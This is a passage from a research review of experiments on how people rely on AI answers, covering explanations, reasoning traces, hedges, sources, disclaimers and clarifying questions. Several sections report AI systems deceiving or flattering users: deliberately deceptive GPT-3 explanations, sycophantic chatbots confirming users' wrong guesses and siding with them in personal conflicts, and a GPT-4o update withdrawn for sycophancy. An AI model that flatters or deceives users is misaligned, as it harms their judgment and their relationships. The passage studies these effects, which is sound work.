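If checking requires expertise, experts should benefit most. In the 2024 trial, clinicians with more experience of examining skin lesions under magnification gained slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). In the 2025 trial, there was no such relationship with years of experience as a dermatologist. The two trials measured experience differently, so this is weak evidence either way.

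In the law-school experiment, students were far more accurate with the AI's explanations than with the experts', even though both were written arguments that readers could check against the questions. This suggests that checkability wasn't all that mattered. Students also rated the AI's explanations as clearer (4.40 out of 5, against 3.70 for the experts'). Clearer arguments may take less effort to check, but the experiment didn't measure that effort.

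*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) asked 218 people to rate the suitability of six job applicants. They saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's rating, which was accurate for three applicants and far too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of the algorithm's assessment of five qualities, including work experience, final grade and English skills.

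The researchers designed these charts to expose mistakes. One chart showed English skills and the final grade counting against an applicant whose CV showed fluent English and an above-average grade. A participant who compared the chart with the CV would have seen that the algorithm's judgment made no sense.

People found the inaccurate ratings less expected than the accurate ones and moved further away from them. But they stayed about a third of a standard deviation closer to the inaccurate ratings when they had explanations. The explanations made people feel that they understood the algorithm better, but didn't make the inaccurate ratings seem more surprising.

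This result comes from an exploratory analysis, although Hunsicker and colleagues had mentioned in advance that explanations might simply convince people. Six graduate students gave the "true" ratings, which are a reasonable reference but don't establish who would do well in the job. Still, the effect was the opposite of what the charts were meant to achieve.

This result shows that giving people the means to check an answer isn't enough to make them check it. That is consistent with Fok and Weld, who say that being able to verify the answer is necessary for explanations to help, not that it is sufficient. The charts also may not have made checking easier, since participants already had the CV on the same page and could judge the applicant from it directly. Comparing the CV with five bars was extra work, and a participant who skipped it saw a low rating and five apparent reasons for it.

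#### Making the account testable

People may use the account to explain any result after the fact, by saying that an explanation was easy to verify if it helped and too hard to verify if it didn't. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure how hard it is to check an answer before they test whether an explanation improves decisions. They could time how long people take to confirm or reject an answer with and without the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues came closest to this by varying the difficulty of the mazes and the explanations.

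The claim also needs to be narrower, since merely persuading users to follow the AI can raise their average accuracy when the AI is more accurate than they are. But an unverifiable explanation can't be expected to help people catch the AI's mistakes, which is usually the more important test for a safety measure.

Even an explanation that people can check helps only those who make the effort to check it. Designers can try to encourage this, for instance by having people give their own answer before they see the AI's.

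### What a meta-analysis of 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Compared with the better of the two, the combination typically did worse when the AI alone was better than the person, and better when the person alone was better than the AI.

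The first skin-cancer trial may be an example of such a loss. The system was 81% accurate on its own test images, while clinicians who saw its predictions and explanations reached 73.2%. The comparison isn't exact because the images may have differed in difficulty, but clinicians seem to have overruled the system too often when it was right, as well as following it too often when it was wrong.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that included explanations and those that didn't. This fits the small effects in the medical trials, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because the experiments with explanations may also have used different tasks, participants or AI systems, which could hide a benefit or a harm.

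The average also combines very different kinds of explanation. If a marked route through a maze helps people catch mistakes and a bar chart makes them accept more of them, the average effect could be close to zero and a poor guide to either. The meta-analysis covered studies only up to mid-2023, before researchers had done much testing of long written explanations from language models, such as those that helped with the law-school questions.

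## Experiments on chatbots' reasoning, fluency and reassurance

A chatbot can write a fluent argument for any answer, including a wrong one. Users may see only the answer, or they may also see a reasoning trace (the text a model writes before it answers), a summary of the trace, or a justification that a model writes after the answer is settled. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries rather than the traces themselves.

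The reasoning traces, summaries and justifications that a model writes don't have to reflect how it reached its answer. Palod and colleagues cite research in which correct traces were only loosely connected with correct answers. A summary can leave out the step that went wrong. When a model writes a justification, it starts from the answer and only has to find reasons that support it.

### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

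Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves, so they recruited 125 people who had finished high school. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that shows its full reasoning. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

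Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a justification of the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. Other models wrote the summaries, justifications and two-sided arguments. The main measure was the false-trust rate, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | False trust |
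|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer alone** | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| **Reasoning trace** | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| **Summary of trace** | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| **Justification** | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| **Arguments for and against** | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

(Another of the paper's tables implies slightly different acceptance rates for traces, 76% and 55%.)

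The *d′* figures for this experiment showed that people told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with traces and with two-sided arguments, although the abstract credits only two-sided arguments with helping them do so. The paper also says that only two-sided arguments led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did, but the summaries did too.

Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and justifications increased false trust, but the group that saw only the answers had the highest rate. The researchers suggest that these participants knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation. That is plausible, but it means the explanations, if they had any effect, lowered false trust.

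The false-trust rate also depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Someone who accepts answers at random has a rate of 50% in this experiment, but would have a rate of 10% with an AI that is right 90% of the time. The rate also doesn't count right answers that people reject. If people kept the acceptance rates in the table while the AI was right 90% of the time, readers of traces would accept 5.4 wrong answers and reject 22.5 right ones per 100 answers, while readers of two-sided arguments would accept 4.7 and reject 29.1. Whether two-sided arguments are better than traces then depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

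The 6.6-point advantage of traces and two-sided arguments over the answer alone has a margin of error of about 10 points. The paper reports no significance tests, and the experiment doesn't establish that any of the four kinds of text helped.

#### Feeling helped and being helped

Participants also said whether each text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of justifications, which came from a different model that had no part in producing the answer. The rate was lowest, at 56.5%, for the traces, which came from R1 itself.

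The paper's figures make it possible to work out how well people judged answers when they did and didn't feel helped:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace, called helpful** | 89% | 84% |
| **Trace, called unhelpful** | 53% | 22% |
| **Two-sided arguments, called helpful** | 73% | 45% |
| **Two-sided arguments, called unhelpful** | 52% | 50% |

When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted almost every answer. They could tell right answers from wrong ones almost only when the trace had left them dissatisfied. With two-sided arguments, by contrast, people judged better when they felt helped. This is a better argument for two-sided explanations than the one in the paper's abstract, because users can only act on how helpful a text seems to them.

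This argument is still tentative. People rated the text after judging the answer, and someone who has just rejected an answer may call the reasoning behind it unhelpful. Some subgroups are also small, and the last row is based on only about 55 judgments.

Two-sided arguments may make people who already know the material less accurate. Among participants who said they knew the answer immediately, those who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who saw two-sided arguments. The pattern reversed among participants who thought they could solve the problem with more time, who were correct 47.4% of the time with only the answer and 64.0% with two-sided arguments.

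An example in the paper suggests how these arguments might mislead an informed reader. R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but identified none in R1's solution. Objections like these could accompany almost any answer, and they may make people more suspicious without showing them where an error might be.

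### Which layout helps people find mistakes?

The layout of the reasoning may matter as well as its content. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six layouts of GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logic problems. They inserted one error into some of the texts and asked 50 people, recruited in university classes, to find the faulty step if there was one.

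| Layout | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct text | Inserted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct answer** | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| **Plain step-by-step reasoning** | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| **Majority answer from several attempts** | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| **Plan, then solution** | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| **Series of smaller questions** | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| **Reusable template applied to the problem** | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

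Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured layouts but are better at checking plain step-by-step reasoning. The evidence that preference and performance conflict is weak. The most popular layout won by 13 votes to 11, and people gave plain step-by-step reasoning the highest average ratings for how easy it was to understand and how willing they would be to rely on it. So the ratings and the test results mostly favoured the same layout.

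Each participant checked each layout only once, so each row is based on at most 50 judgments. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% match 2 false alarms in 26 and 5 in 24, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in locating errors between plain reasoning and a plan is too large to dismiss as chance. But the layouts had different mixes of errors, since only two of the six had errors inserted in the factual problems, so some of the gap may reflect easier errors rather than a better layout.

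### Length and confident wording

A longer explanation can seem more authoritative even if it gives the reader nothing more to check. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that an AI's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions were right. Of these, 179 saw explanations of different lengths. For GPT-3.5, one of the study's three models, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the typical short one had 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence.

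People were more confident in the AI's answer when it came with a short explanation than with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. But they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People averaged 54% with long explanations and 57% with the briefest version. The data were about four times as likely if explanation length had no effect on this ability as if it had one.

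The study provides some of the clearest evidence that text can raise confidence without improving judgment, because it supports the conclusion that there was no benefit rather than merely failing to detect one. The extra confidence was also unwarranted on the multiple-choice questions, where people already tended to overestimate the AI.

The models could have given readers more useful information about which answers to trust. Their internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones about 75% to 78% of the time, compared with about 59% to 60% for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match those probabilities, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become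 more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, even when they had good reason to doubt the one they were given.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the wording instead of the length. Each of 800 people read an AI's moral judgment of a situation shown in a picture and a short text. The AI's reasoning was either sound or contained a planted flaw (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail), and its language was cautious, neutral or confident.

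People reported an error in 50.4% of the cautious explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their trust in the system barely differed between the three (2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 on a seven-point scale). Park and colleagues conclude that confident language makes people examine reasoning less closely.

However, these percentages appear to include the sound explanations, because they average about 46%, whereas people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed explanations and 15.5% of the sound ones. If so, confident wording may have made people more inclined to call any explanation sound, without making them worse at telling sound ones from flawed ones. Either way, more flaws could go unreported, and a trust questionnaire would not have revealed this.

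Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice. People reported an error in only 39.4% of explanations with a missing step, compared with 69.0% of those with a contradiction. Some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. But across all the flawed explanations, people who noticed no error trusted the system almost as much (3.12) as people who read sound explanations (3.23), while those who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99. Park and colleagues also examined explanations that six current models produced without planted flaws, and found that missing steps were the most common fault.

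### Explanations written to deceive

A false answer with an explanation can be worse than a false answer alone. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, collected 11,780 ratings of news headlines from 589 people. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on it and could then revise their rating. The verdict was sometimes deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw GPT-3's explanation for it.

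A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

The logic of the explanation also mattered. Some explanations gave reasons that wouldn't have established the verdict even if they had been true. People rated their belief in false headlines 0.35 points lower after these illogical explanations than after logical ones, which roughly cancelled the average increase from adding an explanation. This is evidence against the idea that people accept anything presented as a reason, and it is consistent with the Eurovision result, where bogus explanations didn't change people's guesses. The result for true headlines is less reassuring, because illogical explanations were not clearly less effective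 at creating doubt.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They hadn't planned this comparison, and the result may not mean that lies are inherently more convincing. If people already lean towards the right answer, a deceptive explanation has much more room to change their ratings than an honest one.

People who rated themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a cause, but participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so the deceptive explanation may have made some feel well informed.

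### When agreement looks like evidence

A chatbot can mislead users without anyone intending to deceive them. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, can make people more confident in a mistake even when the chatbot states nothing false.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how this can happen even to a perfectly logical user. Suppose you know that the sequence 2-4-6 follows a hidden rule, and you think "even numbers" and "numbers that rise by two" are equally likely. In this invented example, 1,000 possible sequences fit the first rule, and 50 of them also fit the second. You guess "numbers that rise by two", and a chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example. If you assume it picked at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 is 20 times as likely under your guess as under the alternative,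 so you should now be about 95% sure you are right.

But the chatbot picked the example to match your guess. Had you guessed "even numbers", it would probably have offered something like 14-2-38, which rules out the other possibility. Users who guess wrong become surer of the wrong rule, and users who guess right become surer of the right one. On average, belief in each rule stays where it was:

E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

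Here *h* is a possible rule, *d*₀ is what the user knew at the start and *d*₁ is the chatbot's example. The left side is the average belief in *h* after the example, and the right side is the belief before it. Examples chosen regardless of the user's guess would instead lead a logical user towards the truth over time.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who had to discover that the rule was "even numbers". Over three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds they received a new sequence from GPT-5.1, which had different instructions in each of five groups:

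| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **To fit the person's guess** | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| **No special instructions** | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| **No instructions on sequences, but told to praise the person** | 11.8% | Not reported |
| **To contradict the person's guess** | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| **From a random list of even numbers** | 29.5% | −56.8 |

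People did about as badly with the chatbot's ordinary behaviour as when it was told to confirm their guesses. They became more confident, and almost none found the rule. With random sequences, about five times as many people found it. Random sequences also made people far less confident, which was appropriate because most were still wrong.

In the random group, 16.1% of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. This may make the random sequences look somewhat better than they were, but it could hardly explain a fivefold difference. The task was abstract and took about five minutes, so the size of the effect may be very different when people ask about their health or their politics.

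Contradicting people's guesses lowered their confidence but did not clearly help them find the rule: 14.1% found it, against 8.4% of those whose guesses were confirmed (*p* = .14). Doubt alone wasn't enough, and people also needed informative examples. People did no worse with the chatbot that openly praised them than with the ordinary one. The harm seems to have come from the choice of examples rather than from compliments, which would make it harder for users to notice.

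### Flattery about personal conflicts

Many people ask chatbots about situations that, unlike a number sequence, have no right answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first gave 11 models posts from an online forum whose community had judged the writers to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

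They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the community. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower average ratings on a seven-point scale were with the flattering chatbot:

| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
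|---|---|---|
| **Belief that one was in the right** | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| **Willingness to repair the relationship** | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, people also rated the flattering replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that judged its chatbot by these ratings would choose the version that left people less willing to apologise.

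The experiments show that people's intentions depended on which of the two chatbots they used, and that users preferred the one that took their side. But there was no group without a chatbot, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery raising people's certainty and how much from the other chatbot lowering it. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. In the second experiment, no one could check who had been at fault.

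In an exploratory analysis, the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was less likely to consider their point of view. This may explain its effect on users, because someone who reads only about their own reasons may feel understood without learning anything that could change their mind.

### Worse results that users don't notice

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a task where performance could be measured. They asked 24 students to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. A chatbot agreed with the students' mistaken beliefs about what was wrong with one program, while another chatbot based on the same model corrected those beliefs for the other program.

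Students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, correcting fewer of their misconceptions and spending more time following unhelpful advice. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness and reliability, and 71% said they had noticed no difference between them. The study had so few students that it could have missed a modest difference in ratings, but the ratings clearly did not reflect the large difference in results.

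The experiment may overstate what an ordinary chatbot could achieve by being less agreeable, because another model, which had the solutions, first identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot. Without this help, a chatbot would sometimes tell students they were wrong when they were right.

Friendliness is separate from agreement. Cheng and colleagues varied whether replies sounded human or machine-like, and flattery had similar effects in both styles. This is limited evidence about warmth, since a reply can sound human without being warm. Friendliness and agreement may still be linked in practice. Palod and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic. If they are linked, a developer who wanted only a kinder tone might also get a chatbot that agrees with more of its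 users' mistakes.

Companies can create the same problem by training models on user satisfaction. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because it was excessively sycophantic. Bo and colleagues report OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

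Changing what users think of a chatbot may not change how much it influences them. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed the evidence for each claim. In a study of 26 people, the interface lowered trust in the model but did not detectably change how much people relied on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) bases the finding in its title on an experiment in which 2,800 people discussed their own disputes with a flattering chatbot.

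## Experiments on warnings, uncertainty wording and forced reflection

A warning can fail by leaving an AI's influence unchanged, as the labels on the flattering chatbot did. It can also make people reject good answers along with bad ones, which replaces over-reliance with under-reliance (as defined in the acceptance table).

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think for themselves when they make a decision. Doctors use versions such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions for AI advice. In one, people decided alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked to ask for it.

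The 199 people in the analysis looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. For comparison, some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and others worked without AI.

When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised the rate at which people found the right ingredient in these cases from 8% to 27%, but people without any AI found it 49% of the time.

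Over all the meals, however, people found the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). The paper's tables don't show accuracy on the three quarters of meals where the AI was right, but the other figures imply that it fell from about 72% without forcing to about 67% with it. This loss seems to have roughly cancelled out the gain on meals where the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the drops in trust (3.91 to 3.72) and in willingness to use the system often (3.78 to 3.62) were not statistically significant. The stronger evidence is correlational. People handled the AI's mistakes best with the designs they trusted and liked least, which is partly to be expected, since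 someone who has just caught an AI making mistakes has good reason to trust it less.

The dislike came mainly from people who said they enjoy demanding thinking. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 with forcing, while other people's stayed at 3.93. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing helped the first group more. Their conclusion holds for the full task of choosing both ingredients, but when the AI was wrong, the two groups improved almost equally at finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

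### "I'm not sure, but..."

A chatbot can also express doubt in its answer, and the wording can strongly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, and on answers that began "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. Whether expressing doubt improves decisions depends on which answers it leads people to reject.

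Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. One group saw half the answers with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw half the answers with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A control group saw no hedges. Everyone could follow links or search the internet.

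The group that saw first-person hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% in the control group. The group with impersonal hedges got 67.9%, which was not a significant improvement. An exploratory analysis separates the AI's right and wrong answers:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Control group** | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| **First-person group, answer without hedge** | 92.2% | 56.4% |
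| **First-person group, answer with hedge** | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| **Impersonal group, answer without hedge** | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| **Impersonal group, answer with hedge** | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Kim and colleagues attached the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. Accordingly, the first-person hedge lowered acceptance without making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones (calculated *d′* was about 1.3 with and without it). The hedge could still help indirectly by prompting people to look things up. They searched the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

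The first-person group was also nearly as accurate on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on those with one (75.7%). Both figures are well above the control group's, though they come from separate statistical models and are only roughly comparable. Perhaps seeing a few hedges made people more careful with every answer. If so, comparing hedged and unhedged answers within the group understates the benefit of hedging.

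The first-person hedges made people less inclined to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25). People without AI did as well as any group that had it, answering 74.2% of questions correctly. They searched the internet for about 93% of the questions, while the AI the other groups used was wrong half the time.

A real chatbot's hedges could help more than random ones if they appeared mostly on wrong answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, consider poor calibration a main weakness of this approach, because models' answers are often worded more confidently than their accuracy warrants.

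#### Showing the probabilities instead

A system can also show its uncertainty in numbers. On the law-school questions that Cohen and colleagues used, some students saw the probability the AI gave to each option. They accepted 55.0% of its right answers and recovered from 35.0% of its wrong ones. Students who saw only the answer accepted 62.5% and recovered from 27.5%. The two groups' total scores were about the same.

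People may be poor at using such numbers. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers would have been if software had used the AI's answer whenever its top option was far enough ahead of the next, and the student's answer otherwise. This rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the students using the same probabilities. The rule was worked out afterwards from those students' own responses, so it still needs to be tested on new people.

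### Sources and visible contradictions

Sources differ from a hedge in that they give people a way to find out whether the answer is right. Kim and others tested them in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), with 308 people and eight factual questions each. The questions were ones that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers from a supposed AI called Theta, with or without an explanation and with or without three links:

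| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer alone** | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| **Explanation** | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| **Sources** | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| **Explanation and sources** | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people accept more of both right and wrong answers. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what a safety measure should do, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant (*p* = .002). Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers.

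Even with sources alone, people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. One reason is that 189 of the 308 never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so some of this gap may reflect differences between the two groups. The links were real and mostly accurate, which a chatbot's sources may not be.

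The sources improved decisions, but the mere presence of links also made people more confident in the many mistakes they still made. On a seven-point scale, confidence in wrong answers rose from 4.92 with the answer alone to 5.43 with sources, and to 5.61 with sources and an explanation.

Some explanations of wrong answers contained contradictions, such as a claim that skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, followed by figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This comparison rests on only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. None of the right answers had contradictory explanations, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also lead people to reject a right answer.

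In a smaller study from the same paper, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then revisited the questions with suggested prompts for challenging it, such as asking for sources or telling it to try again. They changed their answer in 3 of 47 attempts, each time from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in 8. Several said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, though repetition is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

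### Disclaimers, highlighting and unstated answers

These experiments use different tasks and participants, so it is hard to say which intervention works best. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three interventions in a single experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two law-school logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o, chosen at random, and answered again.

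One group saw the ordinary advice. Another saw it with a fixed reminder to verify the information. A third saw it with highlighting on the words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw an argument for an answer that never stated the answer itself, so that readers had to work it out. These are the results for the logic questions, in cases where the AI disagreed with the person's first answer:

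| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary advice** | 66% | 56% |
| **Disclaimer** | 71% | 44% |
| **Highlighted words** | 52% | 38% |
| **Unstated answer** | 58% | 37% |

All three interventions reduced over-reliance, but highlighting and unstated answers also seem to have made people follow correct advice less often. The pattern was stronger in the jar task. When the advice left out its final calculation, the share of people who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, and the share who moved towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%. People were about as poor as before at telling good advice from bad, and ignored more of the advice overall. No intervention significantly improved final accuracy on either task.

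The disclaimer on the logic questions is the exception. Bo and colleagues divide the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice, and this ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (*p* = .04). But they compared this ratio twelve times, for three interventions at each of four settings, and found no other significant improvement. One such result could easily arise by chance. The disclaimer did not clearly improve results on the jars.

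Throughout, people's confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had used the advice well. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than when they had chosen well. The disclaimer again looked better than the rest, because people who followed the AI gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right. People nevertheless rated the advice as less helpful with any of the three interventions than without.

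#### How much is known about disclaimers?

Few controlled studies have tested standing disclaimers, though many chatbots carry one. Bo and colleagues mention a classroom study in which a similar reminder reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists two studies. In one, Kıyak and colleagues worked with medical students who were using ChatGPT for diagnosis, and tested the standard warning that it can make mistakes. The other tested a general disclaimer on AI-generated misinformation.

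*The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that disclaimers create overconfidence, but its evidence is thin. In its study, 52 mostly young and highly educated people rated their trust and how correct the answers seemed. The study did not measure what they did with the answers or whether they had read the disclaimer.

A short experiment also can't show how a disclaimer affects someone who has seen it many times. Bo and colleagues expect that people may learn to ignore a constant message, and suggest that it may work best for new or occasional users.

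### When a helpful question reduces checking

An intervention meant to improve a chatbot's answers can affect how carefully people check them. Chatbots increasingly ask clarifying questions before they answer, to tailor the answer to the user. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences.

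Each person saw one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. In the smart-lock case, for example, the assistant might recommend a lock that someone could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would arrive after the deadline. People who had answered questions accepted 76% of the sound recommendations unchanged, compared with 61% in the other group. They accepted 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39%.

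They spent less time reviewing the recommendations (55 seconds on average, against 81) and felt less need to double-check them. They were also more confident in using a recommendation unchanged (68 out of 100, against 61) and more satisfied. Ratings of general trust did not differ significantly.

Some of the extra acceptance was deserved, because the assistant had tailored its recommendations to people's answers and they asked for fewer changes based on personal taste. But a tailored recommendation that broke a requirement was still faulty. People were also more likely to accept a faulty recommendation if the fault was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (60%) than if it was elsewhere (43%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that a question and its answer make that part feel settled. People may also stop looking once they see their own preference in the text. The experiment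 can't separate these explanations.

Even when people said afterwards that they had noticed the broken requirement, they had left that part of the recommendation unchanged in 24% of cases.

### Comparing the two kinds of error

The table shows how each intervention changed the two kinds of error, in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements in both columns.

| Intervention | Experiment | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
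|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | −10 | −6 |
| Disclaimer, logic questions | Bo and colleagues | −12 | −5 |
| First-person hedge | Kim and colleagues | −8 | +3 |
| Cognitive forcing | Buçinca and colleagues | −16 | about +5 |
| Unstated answer, logic questions | Bo and colleagues | −19 | +8 |
| Impersonal hedge | Kim and colleagues | −15 | +12 |
| Highlighted words, logic questions | Bo and colleagues | −18 | +14 |
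| Explanation | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | +5 | −11 |
| Clarifying questions | Zheng and colleagues | +13 | −15 |

The tasks and measures differ too much to interpret small gaps between rows, and several of the individual changes could be due to chance. Only sources and the disclaimer reduced both kinds of error, as the two-sided explanations in the earlier chatbot experiment also appeared to. The result for sources is easier to believe because they gave people new information about each answer. The disclaimer was the same under every answer, so it could help people tell right answers from wrong ones only by making them read more carefully.

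For the interventions that trade one error for the other, much depends on how often the AI is right. If a share *p* of its answers is right, the total number of errors falls only if

(1 − *p*) × (drop in wrong answers accepted) > *p* × (rise in right answers rejected)

Most of these experiments used an AI that was wrong half the time, which favours interventions that make people more suspicious. If an AI were right 90% of the time and gave 1,000 answers, each with a first-person hedge, people who reacted as they did in the medical experiment would accept about 8 fewer wrong answers and reject 27 more right ones. The hedges would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it may well be in medicine.

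The trade-off improves if the AI hedges more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If it hedged on half of its wrong answers and only 5% of its right ones, people would accept about four fewer wrong answers and reject about one more right one.

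## What users believe about their own results at work and in everyday use

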